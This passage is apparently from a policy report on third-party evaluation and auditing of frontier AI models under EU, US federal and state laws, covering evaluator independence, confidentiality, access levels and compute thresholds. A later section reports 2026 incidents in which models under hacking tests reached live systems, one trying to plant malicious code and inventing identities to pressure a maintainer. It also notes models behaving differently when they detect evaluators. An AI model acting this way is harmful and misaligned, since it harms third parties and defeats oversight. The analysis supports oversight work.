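| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also an assessment by a licensed IVO at least every six months |

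The new criteria would cover some companies that the state laws miss. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit, even though its revenue is far too low for the Illinois requirement to apply. A supporter argues in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, that this approach spares smaller innovators from unnecessary rules.

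Spending is a poor measure of danger. A company that spent $20 billion and earned $4 billion over three years would not need an IVO, however dangerous its model. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them, so if cheaper training methods allowed small companies to build dangerous models, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

#### What the auditor and the IVO would do

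The compliance audit closely follows the one in Illinois, but the auditor would have access to staff and computer systems as well as documents. The auditor would need no federal licence. Unlike Illinois, the federal government would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which should make it harder to pass an audit by promising very little.

IVOs would judge whether a very large developer's precautions are good enough, including for models it uses only internally. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how large and how likely each is. Under this test, an IVO could justify the release of a risky model that also speeds up medical research. The test would be very hard to apply consistently because both sides of the comparison depend on guesses, so two IVOs could agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about whether its risk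 is acceptable.

An IVO would have to report at least every six months, or more often depending on how severe the risks are and how they develop. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident or a major change to a model. If an IVO learned that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, it would have to report this within seven days.

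Suppose an IVO reports on March 1 that a company's safeguards against biological misuse are too weak. The report goes to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company cannot ask for changes to the final text before the government sees it. By March 15, the company must explain what it has done or plans to do. The IVO then has up to seven days to state whether that is enough. By March 31, the company must send the government its response and the IVO's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the original report.

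The bill does not expressly require the company to follow the IVO's advice, though the Under Secretary's rules could require corrective action in some circumstances. If the IVO concluded that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model for up to 45 days after a preliminary finding, and for renewable 90-day periods after a full finding. These emergency orders would be the government's only lawful way to restrict a model on that ground, so it could no longer use an export directive like the one against Anthropic in June for that purpose.

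#### Licences, lawsuits and lenient evaluators

The developer would choose its IVO and, presumably, pay it. The bill leaves detailed rules on conflicts of interest and funding to the Under Secretary, who may license only applicants that have shown their independence from the AI industry. The bill does not specify how a firm whose income comes from AI developers could meet this condition.

An IVO must lose its licence if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate precautions, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This resembles the reward for accuracy in Gujarat, because the IVO's future income depends on being right. The Under Secretary could also order another assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, much as the technicians in Gujarat repeated measurements. But these assessments would be optional, and catastrophes are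 rare enough that a lenient IVO might keep its licence for years.

Fathom, which sponsored SB 813 in California, supports the bill partly because it expects competition among licensed IVOs to improve their methods. But competition can also reward leniency, as it did in Gujarat, where auditors competed for clients who preferred low readings. Whether IVOs compete to be rigorous therefore depends on whether they worry more about how the Under Secretary would respond to lenient evaluations than about losing clients.

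Under the bill, an injured person or a victim's family could sue an IVO after a catastrophe only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, lawsuits after a single disaster could bankrupt a small evaluation firm, and insurers might refuse to cover it. But the bill would protect even a careless IVO. Transparency Coalition points out that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the books of the energy company Enron. The threat of ruin had not made Andersen careful enough, and the bill would weaken that threat for IVOs.

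#### What would happen to the state laws

The June draft would have blocked state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The July bill has no time limit. It bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning outside audits and evaluations, incident reports, or transparency about catastrophic risk.

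The word "new" makes it somewhat unclear whether the clause covers laws already in force. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as examples of what the clause targets. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the clause as preventing states from passing new laws. Courts might have to decide which reading is correct. California's register would probably survive either way because its obligations fall on auditors, but they would have less state law to audit against.

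If the president signed the bill on March 1, 2027, its limits on state laws would apply at once, since the bill gives no later date for them. Federal compliance audits would start by March 1, 2028, two months after Illinois had planned to begin its own. Very large developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed the first one with capacity to take on a client. If that happened on March 1, 2028, their deadline would be March 1, 2029.

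The Under Secretary must write the licensing rules within 180 days, but has no deadline for issuing a licence. An administration that disliked the scheme could license nobody, so the duty to hire an IVO would never begin. States still could not impose their own evaluations. Congress could prevent this by letting states enforce their laws until the federal assessments start.

The bill does not appear close to passing. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the 11 AI bills House committees approved over the summer had reached a full House vote by September 17.

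### Other ways to pay evaluators

None of these laws and bills requires the combination tested in Gujarat, in which someone other than the company chooses the auditor and a central fund pays. Anthropic came closer in a June 2026 policy framework, which the California committee quotes at length. The framework suggested government funding or a common pool, so that evaluators would not depend financially on any one developer. It also suggested licensing evaluators and supporting new organisations.

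A pool need not cost much. If six very large developers each contributed $5 million a year, it would have $30 million a year. Each contribution would be about 0.3% of average annual revenue for a company that just met the federal threshold of $5 billion over three years. The FRONTIER Act already provides for fees to cover the cost of registering large developers, and Congress could use similar fees to pay evaluators. A public body would have to assign the evaluators, because developers who chose their own could still reward lenient ones by choosing them again.

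Public money is another option. The think tank interface has called for competitions, grants and other funding from the AI Office and EU member states to ensure there are enough evaluators. It also wants European governments to consider expanding their own testing institutes, like those in France and Britain. Government testers do not depend on developers' fees, but they can face political pressure, as critics of the US review scheme have argued.

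Some evaluators can risk offending developers because they have other sources of income. A member of Redwood, an AI safety research group, writes in the discussion of the LessWrong post *Notes on axes of variation in third-party risk assessment* that losing official relationships with developers would be unfortunate but would not threaten Redwood's existence. Such groups could make good evaluators, but their donors may have their own views about AI.

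In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. They would learn far more than visitors who see a few documents. In Krywko's *Scientific American* article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, expects evaluators to find it hard to criticise people who have become their friends.

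A ban on fees tied to results would not prevent this. Rotating the evaluators might help, but each new team would need time to learn how the company works. The Digital Services Act's ten-year limit is probably too long for people who sit beside the engineers they assess.

### Too few evaluators

Nobody has published a reliable count of the organisations that can evaluate frontier models for catastrophic risk. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) calls AI assurance, the wider business of checking AI systems, an "emerging field". One estimate, cited by interface, is that this market will be worth $276 billion a year by 2030. But most of that work may not involve catastrophic risk, and a firm that checks hiring software for bias cannot necessarily assess whether a model could help someone make nerve agents.

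The assessments would require a modest number of people. Suppose six companies qualify as very large under the FRONTIER Act, each needs two assessments a year, and each assessment occupies ten experts for three months. The 12 assessments would take 360 months of work, which 30 full-time experts could do in a year. These experts would be hard to find because each team must cover biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and corporate governance, and its members must be free of conflicts of interest.

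Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can examine that role's work. He also thinks that access to a million documents is useless without access to the people who wrote them. Audits of this kind would need larger teams and more of the developer's staff time, while a compliance audit can be much smaller.

Even a skilled evaluator may get misleading results. Krywko reports that Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. A model might likewise behave better when the user appears to be an evaluator. Newer models' visible reasoning no longer shows when they have identified the user, and Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says researchers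 do not yet know how to solve the problem.

New rules on evaluators could reduce the supply of evaluators before they increase it. If a biologist left a developer's safety team in June 2029 to join an audit firm in California, AB 1405 would bar the firm from assigning her to audit her own work for that developer until June 2030. This is reasonable, but a small firm that hired her for that expertise would have to find her other work for a year.

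The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on how many licensed IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand, what keeps new ones out of the market, and how independent they are. The first report would be due a year after the bill became law, possibly before the Under Secretary had licensed any IVOs.

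## Keeping secrets and dangerous capabilities safe during outside evaluation

Even a skilled, honest and independent evaluator can leak secrets by accident, for example by losing a laptop. Laws that give outsiders deeper access to dangerous models therefore also need rules on secrecy. The European and American texts have such rules, but they mostly let the developer choose the precautions. A developer can use this discretion to keep an evaluator from learning much, as well as to prevent leaks.

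### What a leak could expose

Outside evaluation puts three things at risk:

- Trade secrets, such as a model's design, the make-up of its training data, and the software that turns it into an agent. A leak mainly hurts the developer, whose competitors could copy expensive work.
- The model weights. A thief who has them can run the model anywhere, without its safeguards.
- Findings that would help an attacker, such as prompts that defeat the safeguards, or a transcript in which an unprotected model gives good advice about a pathogen.

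Charnock and colleagues describe how different kinds of access endanger each of these.

| What the evaluator gets | What it mainly endangers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Few secrets, but the evaluator may discover ways around the safeguards |
| A version without safeguards | Dangerous answers could leak, or the evaluator could misuse the model |
| Next-word probabilities | Trade secrets about the model's size and design |
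| Activations and gradients | Trade secrets and, in extreme cases, the weights |
| Documents on training data and design | Trade secrets |
| Documents on safeguards and past tests | Findings useful to an attacker |

Researchers including Nicholas Carlini have worked out details of a model's design from seemingly harmless next-word probabilities. A language model computes a score for every token it could produce next, perhaps 100,000 of them, from a much shorter list of internal numbers, perhaps 8,000. The scores therefore cannot vary freely. Someone who collects the scores from 10,000 prompts can use ordinary linear algebra to show that only 8,000 of these sets are independent and that the rest are combinations of them. This reveals the size of the model's internal layers, which many developers keep secret.

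Activations and gradients could help someone reconstruct parts of the weights. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators are unlikely to leak what they learn, and note that evaluators can do much of this work while the model stays on the developer's servers. A thief who broke into the evaluator's office would then find no copy of the weights, but might still find prompts that defeat the safeguards, which evaluators can collect through ordinary queries.

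Know-how can also leak without anyone breaking a rule. An evaluator who works for several developers may unknowingly carry ideas from one to another, even under a confidentiality agreement.

A court can award a company damages for a stolen trade secret, but nobody can recall leaked weights. This is a reason to allow stricter precautions for weights and dangerous findings than for ordinary business secrets. The state texts don't make this distinction. In Illinois, a developer may impose the same restrictions to protect a trade secret as to protect public safety.

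### The confidentiality clauses compared

| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | Illinois law | Massachusetts proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security terms for outsiders | Evaluators need appropriate security and must agree to protect commercial secrets | None, since the law requires no evaluators | Developer may impose "security protocols", such as on-premises review and limits on notes | The same, but the protocols must be "reasonable" |
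| What the regulator receives | Full report on the model | Published documents and confidential summaries on internal use | Redacted audit report and summaries on internal use | Redacted audit report and summaries on internal use |
| Check on what the developer removes from public documents | AI Office has the full text | Developer must describe and justify each redaction | The same, and the auditor sees the full text | Evaluators judge the redactions in the risk report |

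#### The European Union

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the act to keep what they learn confidential, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it when they no longer need it. These rules also cover experts whom the AI Office appoints to test a model. A private evaluator hired by a developer is bound to secrecy mainly by its contract.

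The European Commission's code adds rules for those private evaluators. Developers must consider the risk to the model's security and take appropriate precautions before giving anyone deeper access. They must also run background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change the weights of an unreleased model. An evaluator's right to adequate access does not override this requirement.

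The code does not require developers to tell readers what they have removed from the summaries they publish, or why. The AI Office can compare the summary with the full report, so the code relies on the Office to notice abuse.

The national security laws that may require redactions in the full report could include US laws. If US officials told a developer the results of their classified tests, the developer might have to withhold those results from the AI Office.

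#### California and Illinois

California's SB 53 relies more on readers to question redactions. The Future of Privacy Forum lists trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security as grounds for redaction, and the statute also allows redactions for public safety and compliance with other laws. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the original text for five years. If a company says it removed two pages on biological tests to protect public safety, readers at least know what to ask about. But SB 53 doesn't require anyone outside the company to check whether the stated reason is true.

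Illinois copied this rule and added an auditor who can check it. However, the developer also redacts the auditor's own report before the state or the public sees it. The next year's auditor may be the first outsider with a right to compare the redacted report with the original, because the act entitles that auditor to unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under it.

The Illinois General Assembly also exempted certain records from requests under the state's freedom of information law:

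- unredacted audit reports held by the state;
- the auditor's working papers, notes and related documents, if the state obtains them;
- incident reports, employees' reports, and assessments of the risks from models used internally.

Without this exemption, a competitor could ask the state for documents that the developer had shown only to its auditor. The exemption does not protect the documents from hackers. Illinois officials must guard reports on internal use against unauthorised access and restrict them to staff with a specific need to see them. The act does not expressly require the same protections for full audit reports, which could contain equally sensitive material.

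#### Massachusetts

The Massachusetts Legislature's amendment 471 copies the Illinois list of security measures but allows only "reasonable" ones, so an evaluator would have a much better argument against excessive restrictions. Evaluators would also publish their own reports, so a developer could not remove embarrassing findings before release.

The evaluators may remove passages only for the same reasons that the developer may remove them from its own documents. The amendment does not specify who decides if the developer wants to remove a paragraph and the evaluator disagrees. It also lets the developer impose "confidentiality requirements", which a company might cite to block publication. A court would probably reject that argument, because the requirement to publish would mean little if the developer could cancel it by contract.

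### When security becomes an excuse

An Illinois developer could offer its auditor all the necessary documents and still make the audit nearly impossible. Suppose the documents run to 3,000 pages, and the company opens a reading room for two eight-hour days and bans notes. At two minutes a page, the auditor would need 100 hours to read everything. In 16 hours, the auditor could read 480 pages and would have to write the report from memory.

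The auditor could object that this is not real access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, and a court might agree. But only the attorney general can sue, and he or she might not hear of the dispute until the report comes out. Latham & Watkins advises developers to write their security terms into the auditor's contract well in advance. The auditor can then refuse bad terms before starting work, but an auditor with few other clients may accept them.

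A ban on keeping copies can also conflict with auditors' normal practice of keeping working papers so that someone else can check how they reached their conclusions. The Illinois act requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but also lets the developer forbid them to retain materials. The two rules are compatible if the papers stay in a locked archive that the developer cannot alter and the auditor can reopen, but the act does not require one.

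Under the EU code, a developer could set a security standard that no evaluator can meet, such as withstanding a foreign intelligence service, and then claim that it had searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. This would be hard to defend, because the code requires developers to plan their own security against at least insiders and a team of about ten experienced hackers who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. Developers must also consider any other attackers they expect. A company that asked more of its evaluators than of itself would have to explain why in its report to the AI Office.

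Secrecy can also delay bad news, because a company might claim that every serious finding is too dangerous to publish within the EU code's usual limit of 30 business days. Sometimes the claim would be true, but an evaluator could still publish how severe the problem is right away and the method later.

#### Who could overrule the developer

In the EU, the AI Office can overrule the developer by carrying out its own evaluation. No US state body has this power over AI models. An Illinois auditor can refuse to sign, which would leave the developer without the audit it needs. Alternatively, the auditor can describe the restrictions in the report, which must cover the methods and the information reviewed. In Massachusetts, an evaluator could also publish its complaint. Under the New York bill of May 2026, a state office would set the rules on access.

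*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that an independent mediator settle disputes about access quickly, so that a company cannot win them by stalling. It also recommends that auditors draw adverse inferences if a company refuses access without adequate justification. For instance, if a developer will not show the results of a test for biological weapons knowledge, the auditor should not assume the results were good. In financial auditing, an auditor who cannot get enough evidence must qualify the opinion or decline to give one. If AI auditors did the same, companies would lose most of the benefit of hiding documents.

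Developers have honest reasons for many restrictions, but an evaluator cannot always tell which ones. It helps to ask whether the developer's own safety staff work under the same restriction. If those staff can take notes on a document but the auditor cannot, the company should have to explain the difference.

### The case for fewer evaluators

The simplest way to prevent leaks is to let fewer people in. Suppose each evaluation organisation has a 1% chance of a leak in any year, and that leaks at different organisations are unrelated. With *n* evaluators, the chance of at least one leak is

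1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If each evaluator had an independent 1% chance of a leak each year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 9.6% a year with ten evaluators and about 2% with two. Nobody has measured the true rate, so the 1% is only an illustration, but some increase in risk is hard to avoid because each organisation adds staff, computers and passwords.

But evaluators are only one source of leaks. Employees, cloud providers and business partners also have access to models. If the combined chance of a leak from these other sources were 20%, two evaluators would raise the total to 21.6% and ten would raise it to 27.6%. When a developer has already shared a model with dozens of companies, keeping out a second evaluator adds little security.

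Fewer evaluators might also miss more problems. The experts who advised California after the veto of SB 1047 valued outside evaluation largely because many different people would notice different problems. Suppose an evaluator who can send only ordinary queries has a 30% chance of finding a hidden danger. If ten such evaluators worked independently, there would be a 97% chance that at least one found it, compared with 51% for two.

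A law can respond by using fewer evaluators and giving each more access. If deeper access raised each evaluator's chance of finding the danger from 30% to 80%, two evaluators would together have a 96% chance of finding it. That is almost as high as the chance for ten evaluators with shallow access, with about a fifth of the leak risk. The comparison probably overstates the ten evaluators' chance, because people with the same limited view of a model tend to overlook the same things.

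Deeper access also makes each leak worse. Ten evaluators with ordinary access might leak some prompts, while two with copies of the weights might leak the whole model. Using fewer evaluators with deeper access is therefore a good trade only if they can study the weights without taking them away.

Better security is an alternative to using fewer evaluators. If precautions cut each evaluator's yearly leak risk from 1% to 0.2%, ten evaluators would together pose about the same 2% risk as two did before. This would keep the variety of evaluators, but all ten organisations would have to pay for the precautions, and small research groups might not be able to afford them.

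A law can set different rules for different kinds of access. The EU code lets developers choose different numbers of evaluators and different security measures for the public version of a model and the version without safeguards. A developer could let many researchers test the public version but only a few vetted teams test the version without safeguards.

### Safer ways to give access

#### Matching precautions to the threat

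Tlaie and Farrell sort threats to remote evaluations by the attacker's resources, from hobby hackers to state-run campaigns, and by how much the threat depends on intent to harm. An evaluator who stores a password in an unsecured folder creates a risk without malice. A spy who breaks into the evaluator's network acts deliberately and may have a government's money and skill.

Careless evaluators and spies call for different precautions. Passwords that expire and a second login step make a careless evaluator much less dangerous. A developer may have to keep its most sensitive material off the evaluator's network to protect it from a spy.

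#### Vetting and secure rooms

Vetting can include background checks, declarations of interest and training on how to handle confidential material. Government testers with security clearances have already passed background checks. Tlaie and Farrell suggest rehearsing the response to a leak, so that auditors know whom to call. Contracts can add penalties for disclosure, but Tlaie and Farrell caution that these must not weaken protection for whistleblowers. California legislators dropped a clause that would have protected outside evaluators who report dangers to the state, so a strict contract there could leave evaluators unsure whether they can report safely.

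Evaluators can work in a secure room on the developer's premises, where they read documents or test the model on the developer's computers. Other industries have long used such rooms. When one company considers buying another, it may send a "clean team" that sees confidential data but takes no part in business decisions the data could influence. An AI developer could likewise show the details of its training data to two members of an audit team, who would tell their colleagues only their conclusions.

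Tlaie and Farrell consider on-site work the most secure kind of evaluation. In 2025 they thought it was not yet feasible, because governments might treat foreign inspectors as spies and AI has no international body like the nuclear inspectorate. These obstacles apply more to a foreign government's inspectors than to an American audit firm visiting an American developer, so on-site review is practical for Illinois now.

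#### Supervised queries

An evaluator can also work remotely through an interface that accepts only approved kinds of request. The model stays on the developer's servers, and the evaluator might ask for its activations or train a temporary copy without receiving the weights. Accounts can expire automatically and give each person access only to what the task requires. Limits on how much data can leave the system make it harder to copy a model piece by piece.

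Someone should watch for evaluators who misuse an unprotected model, but a developer that reads their queries can train the model for the test. The EU code also forbids developers to store or analyse the queries without permission. A developer could instead record who connected, when, and how much data they used, while an independent custodian kept the queries sealed unless something looked wrong.

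When an evaluator tests a model on a remote server, the developer could substitute a safer model for the one it plans to sell. The evaluator can detect this by comparing the digital fingerprints of the tested and released models, provided the developer cannot falsify the fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a model's files, and even a tiny change to the files gives a different code.

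#### Secure hardware and encryption

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that hides its contents even from the machine's operator. The developer could put its model in an enclave and the evaluator could add its test, and both would receive the result without seeing each other's secrets. Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising technical way to protect this material, but did not know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the non-profit OpenMined had by January 2026 tried the idea with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on modern AI chips, but only with small systems not in commercial use.

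Other methods are further from use. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on data that stays encrypted, but it is far too slow for large language models. A zero-knowledge proof could let a developer show that a model had passed a test without revealing anything else about the model. When Tlaie and Farrell reviewed the field, researchers had not yet shown that this works for models as large as the leading ones.

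A much simpler method is to ask the developer to confirm a fact without showing the evidence. OpenAI once told METR, a non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. Such a confirmation reveals almost nothing to a thief, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it.

#### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine access to the model with information about it in three levels.

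| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries and answers | Minimal, such as a list of the safeguards | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Also limited internal data, such as next-word probabilities, and some fine-tuning | Substantial, such as test methods and how well the safeguards perform | A significant jump in capability |
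| AL3 | Full activations and gradients, and freer fine-tuning | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

Levels like these would let a contract or regulation specify both the access and the precautions that go with it. An AL1 evaluator might need only a secure account, while an AL3 evaluator might have to work on the premises.

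Charnock and colleagues believe the access levels match three standards in the EU code, which defines "appropriate" measures as best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative methods. But the code does not specify which level of access each level of danger requires. A developer can therefore argue that the lowest level is appropriate for a very capable model, and an evaluator can argue that it is not.

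Not every limit on evaluators is for security. In 2025, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. How carefully access is secured probably matters more than whether it lasts one week or four, since a shorter test only slightly reduces the time available for theft. Longer tests mainly take up developers' staff time and may delay a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a single contact person at the company to reduce the work.

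*Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, with very high uncertainty, that a basic audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a more thorough one lasting several months $1 million or more. Audits with continuous access and specialised technical checks could cost several million dollars a year. If the yearly cost stayed below $5 million, it would be under 1% of annual revenue for a company that just meets the $500 million threshold in Illinois.

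### Leaks and accidents in 2026

#### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 40 companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. On the day of the announcement, a few people in a private online forum gained unauthorized access to the model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026).

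*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used this person's access and guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from Mercor, a company that helps train AI models. The group reportedly used Mythos regularly, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its report on April 21. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor.

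David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a leak was "bound to happen", because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. He thought each addition to the group made a leak more likely, which is the reasoning behind the 1% sum. Lindner also said China must already have breached the model, but offered no evidence.

The contractor reportedly did evaluation work for Anthropic, so the case is relevant to laws that require outside evaluators. But nothing in these reports suggests that it was the kind of independent evaluator those laws describe. Companies hire contractors for many kinds of testing, and someone who rates a model's answers may have had much less vetting than a team that tests it for catastrophic risk. The group used the model but, as far as anyone has reported, did not copy its weights, so Anthropic could end the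 group's access after discovering it.

The case is better evidence for controlling accounts carefully than for excluding evaluators. Anthropic might have stopped the group sooner if the contractor's login had worked only for specific tasks, or if unusual use had set off an alarm. Developers can also leak secrets themselves. The public first learned of Mythos because details about it were in a database that anyone could open.

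#### Models that escaped from their tests

The incidents of July 2026 showed that an evaluator can keep every secret and still cause harm if the model acts on the outside world during a test. Confidentiality clauses barely address this danger.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the three break-ins by Claude models that drew the European Commission's attention happened during hacking exercises. The models were told to attack what they believed were simulated targets. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner Irregular had left a live connection open. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have had internet access and found the three incidents in six of them. This is about one run in 23,500,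 but a developer that runs hundreds of thousands of tests can expect rare accidents.

The UK AI Security Institute had a similar accident between July 25 and 28, while testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with their safety filters off. The models took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at two hacking challenges, according to the institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026). In the worst case, described by Pinsent Masons, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. These attempts failed, and the institute knows of no real-world harm.

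The AI Security Institute did not discover the problem until the fourth day, on the morning of July 28, when its monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. Staff began to investigate within minutes and stopped all related evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that a configuration error had exposed the company's tests to the internet, while the institute had given its agents internet access on purpose.

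These accidents show that even an experienced government institute can lose control of an unprotected model for several days, so evaluators of such models need isolated test systems and someone who can stop a run at once. The accidents do not show that outsiders are more careless than developers, because Anthropic was running its own tests in an environment that a partner supplied, and an OpenAI agent escaped from OpenAI's own testing environment the same month.

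In Illinois, and under the Massachusetts proposal, a developer may impose security protocols to protect public safety. These could include a ban on live internet connections, but neither text requires one. A ban could also cause evaluators to miss dangerous behaviour, since some may appear only when an agent can use the real internet. A realistic copy of a few websites would be safer, though a capable model might detect that it is being tested.

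Outside review also helped to uncover one of the accidents. In August 2026, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic noticed a set that its earlier search had missed. In that set it found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real system.

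## Whether the duties rise with risk: one developer and three models

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue has signed the EU's Code of Practice and offers three models. Its oldest, model C, took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. A year later, the developer found much more efficient methods and trained model B with only 4 × 10^25 operations, a large part of them on hacking exercises. Model B is the developer's best model at cyberattacks and is more dangerous than model C. Model A, a cheap chatbot, took 6 × 10^24 operations.

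The table shows the outside scrutiny each model would get under the texts as they stood in December 2026. The Illinois audit starts in 2028, and Massachusetts has not passed its proposal.

| | A (6 × 10^24) | B (4 × 10^25, most dangerous) | C (3 × 10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU act and code | None, unless the Commission designates A | Outside evaluation before release for cyberattacks, and for other risks where B is not similarly safe to C | Outside evaluation before release for every systemic risk |
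| California SB 53 | None | None | Developer discloses how far it used outside evaluators |
| Illinois law | None | None | Yearly audit of how the developer kept its promises about C |
| Massachusetts proposal | None | None | The same audit, and an outside evaluation at least every 120 days |

The EU entries assume that the developer can find a qualified evaluator.

### Why the state laws miss model B

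The three state texts attach their main duties to frontier models, and B was trained with less than half the 10^26 operations needed to count as one. SB 53 requires release reports only for frontier models, as the National Law Review explains, so the company can release B without publishing anything about it. An Illinois auditor need not ask how the company handled B. A Massachusetts evaluator would examine C several times a year but might never examine B, because the proposal concerns catastrophes that a frontier model causes.

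C is also the only reason the company has duties under these texts. If its engineers had found the efficient methods earlier and never trained C, the company would not be a frontier developer, even with $2 billion in revenue and skill at building hacking models. Withdrawing C now would probably not end the duties, because California's definition includes anyone who has ever trained a frontier model or started to.

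Further training could turn B into a frontier model. The state definitions count the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks that a program or person scores. If the company gave B three more rounds of reinforcement learning at 2.5 × 10^25 operations each, the total would reach 9 × 10^25 after the second round and 1.15 × 10^26 after the third. The duties would begin with the third round, even if the first had produced nearly all the improvement in B's hacking ability.

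These laws have a single threshold, and how dangerous a model is does not determine whether it crosses that threshold. Once a model is above it, more compute does not change the developer's duties.

### The EU's second test

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it includes B. Under the code, the need for outside evaluation then depends on whether a model's risk is new. C was the company's first large model, so there was nothing to compare it with, and it needed outside evaluation for every systemic risk. B might use C as its safe reference for some risks, but not for cyberattacks, where B is much more capable than C.

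This works better than the state laws because outsiders examine B's most dangerous ability before release. But the result depends on the order of release. If B had come first, C might have needed no outside evaluation for cyberattacks, provided it was no more capable than B overall.

The EU threshold can still exclude a dangerous model. If A were a model specialized for designing viruses instead of a chatbot, it would need outside evaluation only if the Commission learned of its abilities and designated it.

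### How common models like B are

The example matters because Anthropic has published evidence that dangerous models often take fewer than 10^26 operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, the company's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 fell below that number, many of them well below it, and that these included some that advanced the frontier.

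*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, and that a legal threshold of 10^26 operations may leave out some highly capable models. He wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a training run.

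Counting compute broadly, as the states do, does not solve the problem. According to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), McCandlish clarified that Anthropic's figure already includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 are therefore not frontier models under the California and Illinois definitions, and would not be under the Massachusetts one.

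Anthropic probably still has duties under these laws. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, points out that the post says only "most", so the company's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have taken more than 10^26 operations to train. If either did, Anthropic is a large frontier developer and will need an Illinois audit. But it could stop reporting on its smaller models without breaking the law, and the auditor would not have to ask about them. If no Anthropic model has passed 10^26 operations, and the company has never started training one that would, these laws do not apply to it.

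This evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, and outsiders cannot check it because developers usually keep their training compute secret from competitors. Anthropic also wants a lower threshold, so it has a reason to present evidence that supports one. But McCandlish expects a lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently. That makes it less likely that the company invented the evidence.

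Other developers may use much more compute. On November 30, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, estimated that leading models use roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). That figure is at least ten times too high for most 2026 Claude models, though it could be right for other developers' largest models.

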